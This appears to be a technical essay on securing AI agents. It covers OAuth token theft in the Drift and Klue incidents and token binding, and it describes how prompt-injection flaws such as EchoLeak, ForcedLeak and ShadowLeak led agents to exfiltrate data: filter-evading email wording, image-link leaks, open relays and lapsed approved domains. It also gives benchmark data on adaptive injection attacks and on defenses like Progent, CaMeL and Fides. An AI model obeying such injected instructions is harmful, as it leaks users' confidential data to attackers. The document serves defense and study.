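Salesforce had issued the tokens, nobody had revoked them, and they covered the records the thief requested. Because they were bearer tokens, Salesforce had no further check to make. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, and neither did Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026), a review of this and similar thefts.

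The thief took the credentials from the servers around Drift's model and never had to send the chat agent a message. Making the model resist prompt injection would not have prevented the theft. Keeping credentials out of the model's input, as the IETF draft requires, would not have prevented it either. A check on Drift's runtime before it received a credential would not have caught someone who copied the credential later.

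The assumption that the operator keeps its secrets failed. Salesloft was a known company with a registered application, and a customer that vetted it would have had no reason to suspect dishonesty. But customers couldn't see how Salesloft stored their tokens, and each new customer made the store more valuable to a thief. A security executive quoted by The Hacker News said that many of the targets were themselves security and technology companies. Their own defenses made little difference once a supplier had the token.

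### Binding a token to a key

Sender-constrained tokens would have given Salesforce one more check to make. OAuth has two standard ways to bind a token to its holder's key.

One method uses mutual TLS. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, normally only the server proves its identity. With mutual TLS, the client does so too. Under RFC 8705, the IETF standard for binding tokens this way, Drift would hold a private key and a certificate containing the matching public key. When Drift connected to the authorization server to get a token, it would send the certificate and sign data from the connection's opening exchange. The server would check the signature and record the certificate's fingerprint, a short value computed from its contents, in the token.

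Drift would then send the same certificate when it connected to Salesforce, and sign the connection's opening exchange with its private key. Salesforce would compute the certificate's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the token. If a thief with only the token presented their own certificate, the fingerprints would differ. They could present Drift's certificate, which isn't secret, but they couldn't produce the signature without the private key. An old signature wouldn't work because each opening exchange contains new random values.

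The other method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), comes from Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. Here the client signs each request, so the method also works behind a proxy. Drift would create a key pair and send the authorization server a small signed message, called a proof, along with its request for a token. The server would record the public key's fingerprint in the token. For every later request to Salesforce, Drift would sign a new proof containing its public key, the type of request (such as reading or deleting), the web address, the time, a unique identifier, and a hash of the access token. Salesforce would then make these checks:

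1. The signature is valid for the public key in the proof.
2. That key's fingerprint matches the one in the token.
3. The type of request and the address match the request that actually arrived.
4. The hash matches the token that came with it.
5. The proof is recent, and Salesforce hasn't already accepted one with the same identifier.

A thief who signs with a new key passes the first check but fails the second. A proof copied from a log is valid only for one address and soon expires. The service can also require each proof to contain a random value the service recently supplied, so a thief with brief access to the key can't sign a month's worth of proofs in advance.

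DPoP has been a standard since September 2023, but some products were slow to support it fully. Keycloak (2025), an open-source authorization server, offered it only as a preview until version 26.4, released two months after the Drift thefts.

Neither method protects the key itself. If Drift had stored its key in the environment variables that the thief copied, the thief would have had both the tokens and the key. An operator can keep the key in a hardware module or a cloud service that signs on request and never releases it. A thief then has to stay on the operator's server to get signatures, which gives the operator more chances to notice, and the access ends when the operator removes the thief from the server. Until then, every request the thief makes still carries a valid signature.

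Nobody has published enough about the thief's control of Drift's servers to prove that binding would have stopped the attack, but the network addresses suggest it would have helped. Larsen and colleagues list rented cloud servers and many exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The thief therefore seems to have copied the tokens and used them from outside Drift's servers. Binding prevents this as long as the thief doesn't also take the key.

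### Twelve days or ten minutes

Suppose the furniture retailer from the previous section has a similar chat agent on its website, and a thief copies the operator's tokens at 9:00 on August 8. The operator notices the theft at 9:00 on August 20 and revokes everything. Access tokens last ten minutes. To get a new one, the operator must present a refresh token and prove its identity with either a stored secret or a private key. With the bound tokens in this example, the operator uses the same private key to refresh access tokens and to use them.

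| What the thief obtains | Longest access to the retailer's records |
|---|---|
| Refresh token and the operator's stored secret | 12 days |
| Bearer access token only | 10 minutes |
| Bound access and refresh tokens, without the key | None |
| Bound access token and the key | 10 minutes |
| Bound access and refresh tokens, and the key | 12 days |

With the refresh token and the stored secret, the thief can request a new access token every ten minutes for twelve days, or 1,728 in total. The short life of each access token would protect the retailer only if the thief couldn't get new ones.

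Even then, a prepared thief can take a lot of data in ten minutes. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes logs from two Drift customers that the security company Darktrace monitored. On August 18, the thief logged in to one of the accounts, sent the requests for a bulk export, and deleted a job, all within a minute. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026) reports that in June 2026 someone stole Salesforce tokens from Klue, a company that sells market intelligence, and made nearly 1,000 data requests in 15 minutes. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026). At that speed, a thief with a ten-minute bearer token could take about 1.3 million records if every request returned the maximum,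 which is probably more than one for every customer the retailer has ever had.

Short token lifetimes do little against a thief who is reading tokens from the operator's store as they arrive. They help more when the thief finds the tokens later, for example in last month's backup.

### What customers could have done

One Drift customer, Okta, blocked the thief. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), someone tried to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed because the request came from an address that Okta had not approved. Okta sells identity software, including support for DPoP, so it has an interest in the subject, but it credits a plain Salesforce setting that let customers reject connections from unapproved addresses. Drift had published its network addresses before the attack, so customers could approve only those.

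Few companies had set up these restrictions. Doing so is manual work and requires information from every supplier, Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop. Many online services don't offer the setting. The restriction was enough against a thief working through Tor, but it is weaker than binding in one respect, because a thief who can send traffic through the operator's network passes the check without a key.

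Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage, though they wouldn't have kept the thief out. On August 9, the thief also used tokens for Drift Email to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues explain that only accounts connected to Drift were at risk, so the thief couldn't read the mail of everyone else at the company. Similarly, a Salesforce token that could read contacts but not support requests would have kept the thief from getting many passwords. Some customers may have needed Drift to read those requests, but for the others this limit would have worked even against a thief who had the key and controlled Drift's servers. Limiting each token to a single service would not have helped, because the thief used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce.

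The stolen Salesforce tokens were revoked on August 20, two days after the last export for which Google gives a date. This cut off the thief's access to Salesforce, but the exported data was already gone. Okta recommends the Shared Signals Framework and a standard way to revoke tokens, but these help only after somebody notices the theft. Salesloft at first told customers who didn't use the Salesforce connection that they were safe. Google didn't confirm until August 28 that Drift Email tokens had also been stolen, nineteen days after the thief used them to read messages. It then revoked those tokens.

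Microsoft reports that such activity often looked the same as legitimate traffic from the integration. However, its source addresses were different. Salesloft told customers to treat any Drift connection from outside its published addresses as suspect, and in one of Foulger's cases the account logged in from a rented server while its user was active somewhere else. In the one-minute case, Darktrace's software recommended disabling the account, but the customer had set it to wait for a person to confirm, which is reasonable for most alarms but was far too slow for this one.

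Klue's response in 2026 was much faster. Datadog Security Labs saw the first suspicious activity at 12:56 UTC on June 11. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) says that Salesforce raised the alarm the next day and that Klue replaced its OAuth credentials the same morning. Datadog Security Labs, however, dates the revocation for all customers to June 13. Even so, more than a dozen organizations confirmed that they were affected, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, the regulator of US brokerage firms.

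### Thefts in 2026

A breach much like Drift's soon affected another AI product, a Context AI workspace where people could let AI agents act in their other applications. In March 2026, an intruder entered Context AI's AWS environment and probably took some users' OAuth tokens, according to the company's *Security Update* (2026). One of those users worked at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. The employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have allowed those permissions to apply in its Google Workspace.

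According to Vercel (2026), the thief took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter their Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables, which can contain passwords and keys for other systems. Vercel wasn't a Context AI customer, and Vercel's own customers had no dealings with Context AI. Context AI detected the intrusion in March and shut down the AWS environment, but this didn't cancel any tokens already copied from it. The company learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that tokens had probably been stolen too.

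The permissions in that case were clearly too broad. Neither Context AI nor Vercel mentions token binding or network restrictions in its account, so it is unclear whether either control was in use and failed.

Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* requires partners to adopt four controls by May 11, 2026, on any application that more than two customers use. One protects the code that a client receives during login, before any token exists, and would not have affected the Drift theft. Another cancels refresh tokens after 30 days without use, but each use restarts the clock, so a busy integration's token stays valid. The other two are more relevant. One makes each refresh token work only once, so if a thief and the operator both hold a copy, the second to use it gets an error, which may alert the operator to the theft. The other rejects refresh requests from outside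 the operator's listed addresses.

That address check covers refresh tokens only. A thief can still use a stolen access token from anywhere until it expires, unless the customer has set up its own restriction, as Okta did. The four requirements do not include binding tokens to keys. Some partners were also late, and Docusign (2026) was still introducing the controls in August.

The Klue theft came a month after the deadline. Klue hasn't said whether the controls were on, but Datadog Security Labs found that the thief used refresh tokens in only some of the affected Salesforce accounts. In the others, the thief apparently needed only access tokens, which the new address check would not have stopped.

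Binding might not have protected Klue either. The thief used a stolen GitHub credential to insert token-collecting code into Klue's integration service. FINRA reports that the thief used the tokens on Salesforce directly, while Klue writes that the suspicious activity came from its integration service. If the requests came from outside the service, Salesforce would have rejected bound tokens unless the thief also had the key. But code running inside the service could probably have read the key or had requests signed with it, and Salesforce would have accepted both the signature and the address.

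## Permitted access, unintended disclosure: the EchoLeak flaw

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could have let an attacker steal company data by sending an email, without obtaining any token, unlike the Drift thief, who took tokens and didn't need to send the model a message. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files, and chats. An outsider could email an employee, and Copilot could later send internal data to that outsider while answering an unrelated question, without the employee clicking on anything.

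Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). They reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public sources (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft's notice of June 11, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Neither Microsoft's notice nor an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, included in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists any exploitation.

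Victims could hardly have detected the attack themselves, because they would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft was better placed to check for it, because the final version of the attack sent the stolen data through one of the company's own services.

### From the mailbox to the attacker

Suppose Maria's company uses Copilot and a stranger sends her an email. The mail system accepts it because the company has to receive mail from strangers and the message contains no malware. Microsoft also runs a filter that checks for prompt injection before text reaches the model. Aim Labs got past this filter by wording the email's instructions as a request to the human recipient, with no mention of an AI.

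Later, Maria asks Copilot about a project. Copilot searches the material she can open and gives the model whatever seems relevant. That can include the stranger's email and the project's budget. Her permissions allow Copilot to retrieve both, because the email is in her mailbox and she has access to the budget.

The model now has the stranger's instructions and the company's budget in a single sequence of text. The instructions direct it to put the most sensitive information into a web address in its answer. No access check applies, because the model is writing to Maria rather than opening a file, and Maria is allowed to read everything in that text.

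Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers, but it didn't recognize every way of writing one. If the link belonged to an image, Maria's browser would try to load the image as soon as the answer appeared, so the attack needed no click. The browser could load images only from an approved list of sites. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but several Microsoft services were, and one of them would fetch content from any address it was given. The browser contacted that service, as the rules allowed, and the service acted as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, by passing the request to the attacker's server with the budget figures in the address.

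The link filter and the approved list had ordinary bugs, which Microsoft could fix. The access checks had worked as designed. Copilot had confirmed that Maria could read each document, but no component checked whether the eventual recipient could. Ravia calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source gets the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. A system would have to track where each piece of data came from and who may receive it to prevent such violations in general.

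### Why better credentials would not have helped

Maria's role rightly let her read the budget, and Copilot was working for her. A narrower scope could have reduced what an attacker could take by keeping Copilot away from some files. But an assistant that answers questions about a project needs access to that project's files, and those were exposed as soon as Copilot retrieved them along with the email.

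Copilot's identity was not in doubt either. A check on its runtime would have shown Microsoft's own software in its approved configuration. A sender-constrained token would have made no difference, because the attack leaked data without stealing the token. Short token lifetimes would not have helped, because the whole disclosure took place within one answer.

Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack. Aim Security sells protection against such flaws, so it had an interest in that conclusion, but Microsoft did control the list of approved image sites. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options for limiting Copilot's use of outside communications.

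Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack fails if Copilot never uses email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. They didn't reproduce the attack, so this is a theoretical judgment, but it is plausible because the search component can enforce the separation before the model receives any text. However, Copilot could no longer tell Maria whether a new supplier's offer fits the project budget, which is the kind of question that makes the assistant worth having. Reddy and Gujral would therefore allow outside material when the user explicitly requests it. An attacker's email could still reach the model, but only if Maria chose to include it.

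### A trusted address for five dollars

In September 2025, the security company Noma reported a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Many companies have a web form where potential customers leave their details, and Salesforce stores each entry as a sales lead. An attacker could hide instructions in an entry. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process that lead, the agent would collect other customer records and include them in a request to an outside server. Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak, and Ravia described it to The Hacker News as a variant of EchoLeak.

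Salesforce also had a list of approved sites, but one domain on it had expired. It was available for $5, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Whoever registered it could receive customer records there. Noma, quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, explains that an expired domain "retains its trusted status while being under malicious control".

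Anyone who puts a domain on an approved list is trusting its operator. In EchoLeak the operator was Microsoft, which was honest but ran a service that would relay a request to anyone. In ForcedLeak the original operator had let the domain's registration lapse, and the list would have trusted whoever bought it next. Okta's restriction on network addresses, which stopped the Drift thief that same summer, similarly assumes that the approved addresses stay in trusted hands. If Drift had given up one of its published addresses and a thief had obtained it, Okta would have accepted the thief's connection until someone updated the list.

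Salesforce regained the domain and, by September 8, had begun blocking agent output to addresses outside its trusted list. This check runs outside the model, so it works even when an attacker controls everything the model writes. It protects the data only if someone keeps the list current and no approved service forwards requests elsewhere.

Salesforce had already been adding human approval to Agentforce because of prompt injection. Its *Security Advisories* from August 2025 list ten actions that would now require confirmation, including canceling an order, resetting a password, and updating a customer's contact details. All ten change something, whereas ForcedLeak only needed the agent to read records and produce output. Those steps would have seemed harmless to anyone deciding which actions were risky enough to require confirmation.

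Data can also leak without passing through the user's browser. In a flaw called ShadowLeak, an email with hidden instructions caused ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which had access to a user's Gmail, to visit a web address containing data from the inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the request came from the research agent on the service's side, so it might not appear in the logs of the user's browser or company. A list in the user's browser would not have blocked it. Microsoft's assistant also had another disclosure flaw after EchoLeak, described in the Microsoft Security Response Center's 2026 notice *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, which again required no action from customers.

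### What content filters can promise

A filter for hostile text estimates how closely a passage resembles attacks its developers know about. It can stop crude attacks using few resources and alert the operator to an attempted attack. Its estimate can't be certain, because the same words may be harmless in one email and hostile in another. "Please put together the confidential project figures" is a normal request from Maria's manager but suspicious from a stranger, and a filter that checks only the wording can't distinguish the two.

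A stricter filter blocks more legitimate mail. Suppose the filter catches 99% of hostile emails and wrongly blocks one in a thousand ordinary ones. A company that receives 100,000 emails a day would lose about 100 legitimate messages daily. An attacker who sends 100 different versions of a hostile email, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

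Real attackers can improve by learning from their failures. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Nasr and colleagues on twelve popular defenses. The success rate was nearly zero when each defense was tested against a fixed set of attacks written in advance, but rose to over 90% when attackers adapted to each defense.

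Added safeguards still make some difference. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for a Claude model it has since replaced. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and in 57.1% with them. An access-control system that failed more than half the time against a persistent attacker would be unacceptable.

### How often models still follow injected instructions

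The security company Gray Swan, with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes, ran a public competition to attack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each attacker controlled part of one email, file, or web page that an agent would read. To succeed, the attacker had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave any sign of that action out of its final answer.

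Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 0.5% rate makes Claude Opus 4.5 look safer than it was, because attackers beat it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and successes against every model kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. But the attackers could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a stranger writing to Maria would know much less.

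Newer models do much better on this kind of test. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, and no attack succeeded. If those scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets, the result would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external benchmark.

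Tests that use fixed attacks on a mixture of old and new models give higher averages. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models and 40 tasks, a judge model classified 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised. The models tested go back to Claude 3 Haiku, so the average reveals little about the best current ones. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested hidden instructions in documents, found that Claude Sonnet 5 followed 10.7% of them overall but only 2% of those meant to leak data. GPT-4o, a much older model, followed 40% of the instructions meant to leak data.

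Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspected that low scores reflected weak attackers, so they built a stronger one. They wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent was working on one task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker had to make it use an unrelated tool, such as a health tracker. Sixteen copies of an attacking model worked in pairs, shared notes, and revised their text after each failure. Together they had up to 320 attempts per scenario. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the results were as follows:

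| Model under attack | Scenarios lost within 150 attempts | Scenarios lost within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The attacker's ability mattered a great deal. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario. An unchanged model with a perfect score can therefore start to fail when attackers get a better model.

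These figures do not estimate how often someone could steal data from a deployed product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters that Google normally runs around its Gemini models. They also chose mostly harmless goals, to measure whether a model ignores instructions in its data rather than whether it recognizes a crime. A model that refuses to send out passwords may still agree to log someone's blood pressure. But an attacker can divide a theft into steps that each look innocent, and Aim Labs got past Microsoft's filter with an email that read like office correspondence.

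In a smaller comparison, Kurakin and colleagues left Google's outside defenses on. A different attacking model had 25 attempts against Gemini 3.6 Flash in each of 80 scenarios and succeeded in six of the scenarios. The lower success rate can't be credited to the defenses alone, because the scenarios, the attacker, and the number of attempts all differed from the main experiment.

Unlike these test attackers, an attacker outside a company usually can't see an attack fail on the victim's assistant and try again. But they can subscribe to the same product, test emails on their own account, and send the victim only the one that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

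## Checking tool calls and tracking data: Progent and CaMeL

Because models still follow some injected instructions, several research groups have stopped relying on the model to refuse them. In their designs, the model proposes an action, and ordinary code allows or blocks it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call and its arguments against a written policy. CaMeL (from a team at Google DeepMind, 2025) fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything from outside, then tracks where each piece of data came from.

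Suppose Maria, the buyer at the furniture retailer, tells her agent to send the approved summary of the lamp project to Alice at the supplier. The agent has to look in the project folder, where one document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, whom Maria has never heard of. Zhou and Zhang (2026) use a similar task in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field.

### Progent: a rule for every call

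A tool call has a fixed form, the tool's name and a set of arguments, which makes it much easier to check than the model's reasoning. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions. For Maria's request, one rule might read:

```
allow send_email when {
    to == "alice@supplier.example"
    and cc.length == 0
    and attachment == "lamp-summary-final.pdf"
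}
```

When the agent calls `send_email`, Progent substitutes the actual arguments into the rules' conditions. It checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules, so a matching "forbid" rule overrides any "allow" rule, and it blocks any call that no rule allows.

Suppose the model follows the injected instruction in the document and calls `send_email` with Bob in copy. The rule requires the list of copied addresses to be empty, so Progent blocks the call. The agent receives an error message containing the reason and Maria's original request. It can then send Alice the summary without copying Bob.

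A company can write permanent rules for all tasks, but it can't foresee Maria's specific request. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy from her request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. The request may leave out details the policy needs. For example, if Maria gives only Alice's name, the agent has to look up Alice's address before it can be included in a rule. The model can propose policy updates as the agent learns more, but by then the model is also reading text an attacker could have written.

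To limit the damage, Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if the current policy P already allows every call that P′ allows. Any other update is an expansion. Progent can't list all possible calls, so it translates both policies into logical formulas and has a solver search for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. If the old rule allowed any address at the supplier and the new one allows only Alice's, the solver finds no such call and the update takes effect immediately. If the new rule also lets the agent copy in Bob, the solver finds that call and the update needs approval. Between approvals, the set of calls open to the agent can therefore only stay the same or shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

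The example rule does not restrict the text of the email, which the model writes after reading the folder. If the model follows the hidden line and tells Alice the retailer's highest acceptable price, the call still matches the rule. A rule can require particular wording only if that wording is known when the rule is written. Progent checks the values in a call without recording where they came from.

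### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL builds on a design with two models that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model sees the user's request and plans the work but never sees outside content. A quarantined model reads outside content but has no tools. For Maria's request, the privileged model might write this short program:

```
notes   = read_file("lamp project notes")
summary = read_file("approved lamp summary")
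address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Alice's email address", notes)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=summary)
```

The line about Bob reaches only the quarantined model. It can't add another email, because the program sends just one and the privileged model never reads the notes. But the CaMeL team found a weakness in the original design, as *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains. A hidden instruction can make the quarantined model return Bob's address when asked for Alice's. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends Bob the summary.

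CaMeL adds a custom interpreter that runs the plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they don't carry a right to use a resource. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call based on its arguments and their labels.

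In Maria's case, the policy for `send_email` could require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source and that the recipient have permission to read the attachment. Bob's address came from the notes, which outsiders can edit, so the interpreter blocks the email or prompts Maria to approve it. It would do the same with Alice's real address if that also came from the notes, because it checks where an address came from, not whether it is correct. If the plan takes the address from the company directory, which only administrators can change, the interpreter sends the email without prompting Maria.

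The label for permitted readers also closes the gap in the Progent rule. If only employees may read the retailer's highest acceptable price, that restriction still applies when the quarantined model copies the price into a draft, so the interpreter won't send the draft to Alice.

### Fides: labels without a fixed plan

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan for whatever the agent might find. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that lets the model choose one step at a time while still tracking the data. Information-flow control restricts what data may influence and where it may go. When a tool returns untrusted data, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If the model does read the contents, Fides treats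 its later choices as untrusted.

Fides has two main kinds of policy. One allows an action with consequences only if the model chose it on the basis of trusted data. The other lets data leave only if every recipient may read it. If Maria and Alice may read the summary, and Maria and her colleague Ben may read the price list, only Maria may read a text based on both:

{Maria, Alice} ∩ {Maria, Ben} = {Maria}

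The labels don't cover what someone can work out from the agent's behavior. If the agent emails Alice only when the budget exceeds $50,000, she can learn something about the budget just from receiving the email. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would rule out too many useful actions.

Fides also treats answers to the user as harmless by default, and Progent doesn't check text output, so either system would need an added check to stop a leak like EchoLeak.

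### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these defenses on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a bank, and a travel service. It pairs each of its 97 user tasks with goals an attacker might have, such as sending money to the attacker's account, and hides the attacker's instructions in data that the agent reads. Version 1.2.2 has 949 pairs, while some researchers use a set of 629. The main scores are the share of attacks that succeed and the share of user tasks that the agent completes.

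With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so monotonic confinement gave no protection in this test. The 1.0% reflects how well the model wrote and updated its policies. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that only steered the agent to a different legitimate hotel.

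Other groups have since tested Progent and CaMeL side by side. *SecureClaw* (2026) used the smaller set of attacks. *Kairos* (2026) used several agent models, with GPT-4.1 writing Progent's policies. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) used 15 open-weight models, most of them small. All three groups were presenting competing defenses, so they had some interest in finding faults.

| Test | Attacks that beat Progent | Tasks completed under attack with Progent | Attacks that beat CaMeL | Tasks completed under attack with CaMeL |
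|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 3.8% | 53.6% | 0% | 31.0% |
| *Kairos*, one agent model | 11.5% | 57.6% | 0.2% | 40.7% |
| *Kairos*, another agent model | 5.4% | 70.2% | 0.4% | 37.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, 15 models | 4.9% | 40.6% | 0.1% | 27.2% |

The models and setups differ between rows, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons across rows. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Without a defense, the models that Xu and colleagues tested completed 50.2% of tasks under attack, and 16.7% of attacks succeeded.

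Costa and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with Fides. 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-4o agent, while none succeeded against Fides with its policy checks on, after they excluded cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding untrusted data in variables was not enough on its own. Without attacks, Fides completed 59% of office tasks and 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 75% and 98.8% for the unprotected agent. Fides did better with a stronger model, completing 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

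The defenses also make agents more expensive to run. Xu and colleagues counted tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. An average run used 28,000 tokens without a defense, 63,400 with Progent, and 93,700 with CaMeL. CaMeL used some of these tokens because small models wrote faulty programs and had to repair them. The ranking of defenses by cost may differ in other settings. On 17 tasks in which agents operated a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a cost of $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for Fides. Fides used 17 times as many input tokens, probably because it calls its planning model after each step.

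### Newer models and attacks that adapt

AgentDojo's standard attack has become too easy to resist. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models withstood it in all 20 banking cases without any defense, so the defense under test, which included a strict list of approved payees, had no successful attacks to prevent. It reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. But a perfect score against a fixed attack is weak evidence that a model can resist a persistent attacker, as Google DeepMind's experiment with Gemini 4 Argon showed.

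*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses on five models against attacks that adapt. An attacking model revises the hidden text over several rounds, given only the success rate of each version. PIGuard, a filter for injected text, stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Five defenses kept the fixed attack's success rate near zero on that agent, and only Progent did the same against the adapted attack. This makes sense because an attacker can reword the request to copy in Bob but still needs his address in the tool call, which Progent checks.

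A more direct way around Progent is to attack the model that updates its policy. Shi and colleagues hid instructions telling that model to permit the attacker's tools, and had Progent approve every update. The attack success rate rose only slightly.

Xu and colleagues found a more effective attack, in which they planted a record that matched the user's own description, much as an attacker might add a second Alice to a contact list. The agent can then choose the wrong record while trying to do what the user asked. The attack succeeded against Progent in 32 of 104 attempts and against CaMeL in 2.

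### Who writes the policy

People have to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, which its designers acknowledge is a burden in a passage quoted by Willison. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself. In AgentDojo, 28 policies were enough to cover the tools that change something. A company with hundreds of tools would need many more and would have to revise them as the tools changed.

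Progent gives most of this work to a model, which can make mistakes even without an attacker's influence. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, each agent's own model wrote the policies. Some attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models, and on Qwen3-32B, 132 of 929 did. Some policies were also too strict, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. In the two model families they compared, Progent let more attacks through as the models got larger. But the largest model tested had only 35 billion parameters, so these results don't show how well a leading model would write policies.

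CaMeL also depends on a model to write the plan as a program. A bad Progent policy can let an attack through, but a bad CaMeL program usually fails without doing so, because the interpreter still applies the policies that people wrote. One model's programs failed to run in 68% of cases, but across all 15 models only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL.

Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, uses fixed rules instead of model-written policies. The rules sort each tool's arguments by type, using the tool's description. Values that determine whom or what an action affects, such as recipients and amounts, must appear in the user's request. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and an average run used just 17,100 tokens. But the agents completed only 29.0% of tasks under attack, about as many as with CaMeL. If Maria typed Alice's address, CapLite could let the agent send the summary.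 If the agent found the address in the directory, CapLite would ask her to confirm it. Like the Progent rule above, CapLite doesn't restrict the text of the message.

A model can reasonably write the first policy if it sees only the user's request, because hostile text hasn't reached it yet. After that, a model should only narrow the policy, which Progent can enforce by denying every expansion. If the first policy was sound, its limits then hold even if an attacker controls everything the agent's model produces later. If Progent approves expansions automatically, an attacker who controls the policy-writing model can grant the permission the attack needs.

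An accurate policy can still grant more than the task needs. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for preparing a report. One processes approved records on the company's own machines; the other retrieves a larger set of records and sends it to an outside analysis service. A policy that grants exactly what the second plan needs still exposes data unnecessarily if the first plan would work as well. They suggest that the agent first look for an adequate plan within its existing permissions and ask for more only if it finds none.

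Some rules concern the order of steps, such as requiring someone to approve a summary before the agent sends it. CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, so they can't easily express these rules. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the whole plan into a diagram of possible steps and checks every path before the agent calls any tool. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and tries to fix the plan.

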